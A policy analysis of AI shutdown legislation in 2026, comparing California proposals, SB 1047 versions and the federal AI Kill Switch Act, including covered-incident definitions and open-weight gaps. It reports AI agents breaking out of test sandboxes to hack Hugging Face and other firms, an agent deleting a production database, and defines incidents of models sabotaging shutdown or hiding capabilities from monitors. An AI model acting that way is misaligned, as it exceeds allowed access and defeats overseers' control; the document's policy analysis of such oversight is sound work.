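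The phrase "their models" is clear enough for a hosted model, but for an open-weight model it could mean the copies on the developer's own servers or every copy in existence. Neither the governor's list of proposals nor the longer list in Lost Coast Outpost mentions open weights. Legislators still have to settle the wording, and they can propose new bills when they return to Sacramento on 7 December. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who takes office in January, has promised to move quickly to put "real shutdown authority" into law.

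The table compares what each text asked for with what a developer that publishes its weights could do about it.

| Text | What the developer must be able to stop | Could an open-weight developer comply? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, February 2024 | The model with all copies and derivatives in "a person's" control | Not if this included users' copies |
| SB 1047, June 2024 | Training, the model, and derivatives it controls | Probably |
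| SB 1047, August 2024 | Training, and models and derivatives it controls | Yes |
| SB 53, 2025 | Nothing | No duty to meet |
| Executive order, September 2026 | Frontier models, by a "kill switch" | Depends on which copies count |
| Recommendations, November 2026 | "Their models" | Depends on which copies count |

If legislators leave the phrase as it is, a court might read it in the narrow sense, since judges are usually reluctant to find that a law requires the impossible. Until a court does so, a cautious developer might stop publishing the weights of large models. Some supporters of a kill switch would welcome that, but legislators who want to ban such releases should do so openly and say which models are too dangerous to publish, because a shutdown clause would apply to harmless models as well as dangerous ones.

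They could also copy the words about control from SB 1047, which would give California a duty that developers can carry out and verifiers can test. But it would leave out every downloaded, stolen or escaped copy, and those are the hardest to stop. The duty would also be lightest for the developers with the least control over their models. A company that keeps its model on its own servers would have to be able to stop all of it, while a company that publishes its weights and runs no service of its own would have little to shut down except training and internal copies. The second company could pass its shutdown drill while other people kept downloading and running the model.

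SB 1047 partly made up for this by banning the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk. The November recommendations include independent testing at every stage of training, development and deployment. This could serve the same purpose if the testers also try to remove the model's safeguards and the state can block the release when they find something dangerous.

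## The AI Kill Switch Act of 2026

Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced an AI shutdown bill in Congress on 23 July 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is only 15 pages long, and most of its effect depends on a few definitions near the end.

### What a company would have to be able to do

Within 90 days of the bill becoming law, the Secretary of Homeland Security would have to issue a rule about "covered entities", the companies to which the bill applies. Each would have to keep the technical capability to:

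1. stop inference of its model;
2. end users' access to it;
3. suspend an account, a user or a pattern of use that the company or the secretary considers risky;
4. shut the model down.

The secretary would act through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which would also determine which companies, models and incidents the law covers, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

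A company that hosts its own model can probably do all of this today. In June, Anthropic ended access to Fable 5 in a few hours, but it lacked a milder option. The bill lists several. When writing the rule, the secretary would have to consider a graduated framework that matches the response to how severe and immediate the risk is. A company might slow the model down, give it less computing power, limit who can use it, disable one capability, or suspend the model temporarily. The list also includes moving any operation that depends on the model to a backup system or an earlier version, which Fable 5's customers had to arrange for themselves.

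The secretary only has to consider these measures, along with the risk that they could disrupt critical infrastructure. A rule that required only the four basic capabilities would comply with the bill.

The bill also doesn't require anyone to test the switch before an emergency. California's advisers proposed verified shutdown protocols, but under the bill CISA would have to check a company's work only after an order. Another clause excuses a violation caused by a "technical defect" if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. If a shutdown failed in an emergency because of a software fault, the company could argue that it had a month to fix it. CISA would also publish voluntary standards for shutting models down, but these are due after 180 days, three months later than the rule.

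### When the secretary could give an order

The secretary could order a company to act after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. There are four kinds:

- The model sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- The model does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage.
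- The model conceals a capability, an intention or an action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- There is a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The last of these is very broad. Rozen (2026), in *AI 'kill switch' bill floated by US House lawmakers*, describes it as a risky action that the developer did not intend. The bill's examples are serious, such as a model getting access to its own weights without permission, but the general definition sets no minimum level of risk or damage. In *AI is already too powerful. We need a kill switch* (2026), Lieu mentions an AI agent that deleted a software company's production database in April while trying to fix a credentials problem. That would arguably count, and so might much smaller mishaps. The secretary's order has to be proportionate, which presumably rules out shutting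 down a model over one deleted database, but the secretary decides what is proportionate.

The definition is much less clear about misuse. A model that helps a criminal write malware is doing what its user asked, so this may not count as a loss of control under the bill. If a model helps someone make a biological weapon, the clearest ground for an order is the second kind of incident, which applies only after ten deaths or $100 million of damage.

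A company would have 15 days to report the other incidents after becoming aware of them. The agents that broke into Hugging Face needed only a weekend, so a secretary who relied on companies' reports would usually hear of such an attack after it had ended. California's advisers recommended a 48-hour limit.

### From the order to the appeal

Before giving an order, the secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but wouldn't need their agreement. The company would then have to carry out the order, tell operators and users how it might affect them, and confirm to the secretary that it had complied. CISA would verify compliance by audit, inspection or other forensic review, and the secretary would send Congress a report on the incident.

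The company would also have to preserve the model's weights and telemetry, the records of what the model did. Investigators could then run the model again under controlled conditions to find out what went wrong, and the company could restore the service if the order proved mistaken. The June 2024 version of SB 1047, by contrast, would have let a court order a developer to delete the weights. A company that preserves the weights, however, has to keep guarding a file the government considers dangerous.

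A company that disagrees with an order would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider. If the secretary didn't respond within five days, the request would be considered denied. The company could also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., within 60 days of the order. A petition to the secretary would not pause the order, and the bill doesn't provide for an automatic pause during the court case either.

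This part of the bill works a little like a fail-safe, since the model stays off if an official doesn't answer an appeal. That is sensible if the model is dangerous, but otherwise it is expensive. Under these rules, Anthropic could have appealed against the order of 12 June by 14 June and had an answer by 19 June, 11 days before Lutnick withdrew the order. But the official might not have answered, and the bill sets no date on which an order lapses.

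### What it would cost to refuse

A company that breaks the rules would face a civil penalty of up to $2 million a day, or up to $20 million a day for violating an emergency order. The secretary would have to give the company notice and a chance for a hearing before imposing either penalty, and would consider how serious the violation was and whether the company had acted in good faith.

The smallest company the bill could cover has $500 million a year in revenue from its model, or about $1.4 million a day. A penalty of $20 million a day would be nearly 15 times that. But over a year it comes to

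$20 million × 365 = $7.3 billion,

so a company with $20 billion a year in revenue from the model could pay the maximum and still have almost two thirds of the revenue left, before its other costs. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *AI #179 Part 2*, supports the bill but calls the fine "highly affordable" for a company whose alternative is to stop serving its model. He thinks court orders would matter more. The bill lets the secretary refer a violation to the Attorney General, who can ask a federal court for such an order, and executives who ignore a judge risk penalties for contempt. That route is slower than a fine on paper, though a judge can act within days if the danger is plain.

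### Which models the bill covers

The bill applies to a company only if it meets three tests. The first is the cost of the model's computing power, which must exceed $100 million at the market price of cloud computing in the United States. Suppose that renting an H100 chip costs $2 an hour. Then $100 million buys 50 million chip-hours. If the chips run at 40% of their theoretical speed of about 10^15 operations per second, the developer can perform

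50,000,000 × 3,600 × 0.4 × 10^15 ≈ 7 × 10^25 operations,

a little below the 10^26 in SB 1047. If the price fell to $1 an hour, the same money would buy twice as many operations, and some models would drop out of the law even though they were no less dangerous than before.

The other two tests concern the company's business. The company must offer the model to others through "a programmatic interface, hosted service, or other similar mechanism". Together with its affiliates, it must also have earned at least $500 million in gross revenue from the model in the previous calendar year. A company that provides a model only for personal, academic or non-commercial use is exempt.

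Four invented models, each trained with more than $100 million of computing power, show how the tests work:

| Model | Offered through a hosted service? | Revenue from it last year | Does the bill cover its maker? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A leading hosted model | Yes | $5 billion | Yes |
| Its successor, released this March | Yes | None | Not before next January |
| An open-weight model that its maker also hosts | Yes | $600 million | Yes, at least for the hosted service |
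| An open-weight model available only for download | No | None | No |

The gap in the second row is serious because a model released in January could bring in billions of dollars and still be outside the law until the following January. By then its maker may have replaced it with another new model. Mowshowitz points out that a model's first day is its most dangerous, and expects Congress to fix the test by basing it on expected revenue or the whole company's revenue. A regulator might also avoid the gap by treating a service such as ChatGPT as one continuing system, whichever model it runs.

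The open-weight model in the third row raises the same problem as the phrase "their models" in California. Its maker would have to be able to stop inference of "a covered technology of such covered entity". SB 1047's final text limited the duty to models the developer controlled, but Lieu and Moran's bill has no such limit. If the bill's phrase includes downloaded copies, the maker can't comply. The phrase more naturally means the service the company operates, because operating a model is part of what makes a company a covered entity.

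Rep. Ted Lieu takes the narrow view. In a CNBC interview, which his office summarised in *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), he said the bill as written would not affect open-weight models. He called them "a difficult problem" but did not rule out including them in an alert system later. Adding the word "controlled" would be an easy way to put his view into the text.

The bill reaches some open-weight models through the companies that host them, because a company can be a covered entity without having trained the model it operates. If a cloud company earned $500 million in a year by running the model in the last row for its customers, it would need a way to stop that model. Amazon might likewise have its own duty for the Claude models it sells through Bedrock, in which case the government would not have to rely on Anthropic to pass on the message. The bill would not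 cover smaller hosts or people who run a copy for themselves.

All of these answers could change, because the secretary would have to update the definitions of covered entities and covered technology within 90 days and then every year. For each update, the secretary must consider the burden on small businesses, the need to cover work that could advance AI in national security, and "the manner in which the model weights of such technology are made available". Because nobody can switch off downloaded copies, that last factor could equally support explicitly exempting open-weight models or covering them. Covering them would amount to a ban on publishing them.

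Mowshowitz expects supporters of open models to worry about this but isn't very worried himself. He argues that a government determined to ban open weights already has other tools, so the bill would change nothing. That conclusion seems hasty, because export law generally doesn't cover published weights. A statute that let an official redefine who must have a kill switch would give the government a firmer legal basis than it has now, though it could still face a First Amendment challenge.

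### Incidents during tests do not count

The bill defines a covered incident as one that happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses. The exclusion makes sense because testers routinely try to make models misbehave. If every successful attempt counted as an incident, CISA would receive thousands of useless reports and companies might test less.

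The bill may not cover incidents like the one in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the test used a model OpenAI had not released, while the bill covers companies for systems they offer to others. The prototype that did most of the damage had no customers and therefore no revenue, so OpenAI could argue that it had no duty to report the breach and that the secretary had no power to order a shutdown.

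The government could argue that the red-teaming ended once the agents left the sandbox, since the bill defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment" and a break-in at another company hardly fits that definition. The phrase "other structured testing" weakens this argument, because the bill doesn't define it or limit it to controlled environments. A court could decide either way, and a secretary would not want to face that lawsuit at the start of an emergency.

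Lieu and Moran didn't write the exclusion with OpenAI in mind. The draft on Lieu's website is stamped 13 July, the last day of the breach. According to Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced*, Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, OpenAI identified its models as the source on 21 July, and the sponsors announced the bill two days later. Their announcement, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (Rep. Ted Lieu's office, 2026), presents the bill as a response to the breach, but they kept the exclusion.

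By early August, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed that their models had also hacked other companies during cybersecurity tests. Lieu cited these incidents as a reason to pass the bill quickly. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports more such disclosures in September, including break-ins at government websites. So the bill may not cover the kind of incident that its sponsor uses to argue for it. It would help to make a small change so that an event during a test counts as an incident as soon as the model acts on a computer outside the test environment. Congress would also have to extend the shutdown duty to models a company uses only internally.

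### The case for a federal switch, and against it

Lieu's best argument comes from the Fable 5 order. The government had to improvise with an export law that was never meant for AI emergencies, and it had no option between doing nothing and a worldwide shutdown. "Emergencies are the wrong time to invent procedure", he writes. His bill would at least name the official in charge, list some milder measures and let the company appeal.

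The secretary probably could not have used the bill against Fable 5, however. Amazon's researchers found the jailbreak by probing the model's safeguards, which was probably a form of red-teaming, and nobody reported deaths, large losses or a model that resisted shutdown. Fable 5 had also come out three days before the order, so it had no revenue from the previous year. For the same jailbreak, the government would probably have to use export law again. The sponsors say the bill deals with models that have "insufficient guardrails", but its text does not go that far.

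Lieu also compares the bill to product recalls and to an owner remotely erasing a stolen iPhone. The phone is a good comparison for a hosted model but not for open weights, because a phone has to connect to a network and run Apple's software to receive the command.

The sponsors cite a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 86% of voters supported requiring a guaranteed shutdown capability. As the sponsors describe it, the poll covered only the capability, and people may feel differently about which official should be able to use it. Several AI safety groups back the bill. Mark Beall, president of The AI Policy Network, argues that companies that can stop their agents will earn customers' trust and so be able to sell to more demanding markets.

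In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Lisa Klaassen and Kevin Frazier (2026) warn that it remains "dangerously unclear" who would use the kill switches lawmakers are asking for, what the switches would shut off and when using them would be justified. Lieu and Moran's bill is clearest about who would use them, since it gives the power to one member of the cabinet and does not require a judge or an independent expert to agree beforehand. It is clear about what a switch would shut off for an ordinary hosted model, but vague for one that people can also download. The bill is weakest on when a shutdown would be justified, because an official could find a loss-of-control scenario in a fairly minor malfunction but might have to wait for deaths before acting on misuse. Companies would also be unable to learn much from earlier cases, because the bill exempts the nonpublic information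 they submit from public records requests.

A more hostile argument is that the switch is itself the danger. The Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) opens with an imaginary rogue AI that has disabled air traffic control across the United States and is attacking the electricity grid. It has changed the passwords on its own servers, so the people trying to stop it can't log in. A switch that worked through those servers would then be useless. If hospitals or power companies depended on a model, anyone who gained control of its switch could harm all of them at once, much as CrowdStrike's faulty update did by accident.

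This objection is stronger against a switch built into every chip or every copy of a model than against Lieu and Moran's bill. Under the bill, the secretary would send an order to a company, and the company's staff would carry it out. Staff can already cut off customers, and an intruder with the same access presumably could too, so the bill would not give attackers a new way to stop a service. It would, however, add the risk that a false alarm in Washington stops one. The secretary must consider critical infrastructure when writing the rule, and it would be safer to repeat that duty in the clause on emergency orders. The locked-out staff in the Examiner's example are a reason to have a second way to stop the servers without a password, such as cutting their power by hand. CISA could include that in its standards.

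### The letter in defence of open weights

The day after Lieu and Moran introduced their bill, a group of companies published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026), which doesn't mention kill switches. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), the companies were reacting to Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that came close to the best American ones, and to the possibility that Washington would restrict such models. The letter began with 25 signatories, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Palantir (Lichtenberg, 2026). By 3 August more than 270 companies and organisations had signed, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Hugging Face.

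The letter's signatories make the familiar economic case for open models, citing competition and independence from a single supplier. On security, they argue that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need comparably capable models. They also argue that a few closed models are single points of failure, and that many outside researchers will find more flaws in an open model than one company's staff would.

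The sudden loss of Fable 5 and Hugging Face's response to the July breach support the letter's points about suppliers and defenders. Its comparison with open-source software is weaker, because a programmer who finds a bug can usually point to the faulty lines and publish a correction, while a researcher who finds dangerous behaviour in a model can't point to the faulty weights in the same way.

The letter concedes that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. So Lieu, Mowshowitz and the companies that publish open models all accept that a developer can't recall or switch off a downloaded model. They disagree about what to do. The signatories oppose a ban and prefer protections tied to harms that have occurred. This may be reasonable for fraud, since lawmakers can respond after the first cases. It is a poor rule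 for harm that a single copy can cause, because the model will already have been widely copied by the time anyone demonstrates the harm.

Anthropic was the most prominent company not to sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied ever advocating a ban on open weights. In Anthropic's reply to the letter, he called for safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, and for controls on chip exports and large-scale distillation. He also doubted that open models would generally help defenders more than attackers. He worried that a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while developing and distributing a defence takes years even when everything goes well. Both Anthropic, which sells access to closed models, and Nvidia, which sells chips to those who run open ones, have commercial interests here. Still, testing before release would happen while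 the developer can still withhold the weights, and Lieu and Moran's bill contains no comparable measure.

### The bill's prospects

In late November the bill was still with the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast. Lieu wants Congress to pass it in the lame-duck session, the weeks between the November election and the start of the new Congress in January. If it doesn't, the bill lapses and he will have to reintroduce it. He would then be better placed to promote it, because House Democrats elected him chair of their caucus on 18 November and will control the House from January.

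Passage looks harder in the Senate. In September Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, was planning his own kill switch bill, but Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that there was no timetable for a vote on it or on two other AI bills. Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month, as Lau and colleagues describe, and on 29 September President Trump and leading AI executives instead signed a voluntary safety accord.

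A rival House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would set broader rules on transparency, audits and incident reports. Mowshowitz notes that it also contains an emergency shutdown power, enforced by a Commerce Department official. As introduced, it would stop states from adding obligations in these areas, though one of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, has since proposed letting states keep stricter laws. Lieu has said he would reject a federal bill that limits how strict state rules can be. His own bill has no clause overriding state rules, so if both it and California's proposals became law, a company in San Francisco could receive a shutdown order from either the federal or the state government.
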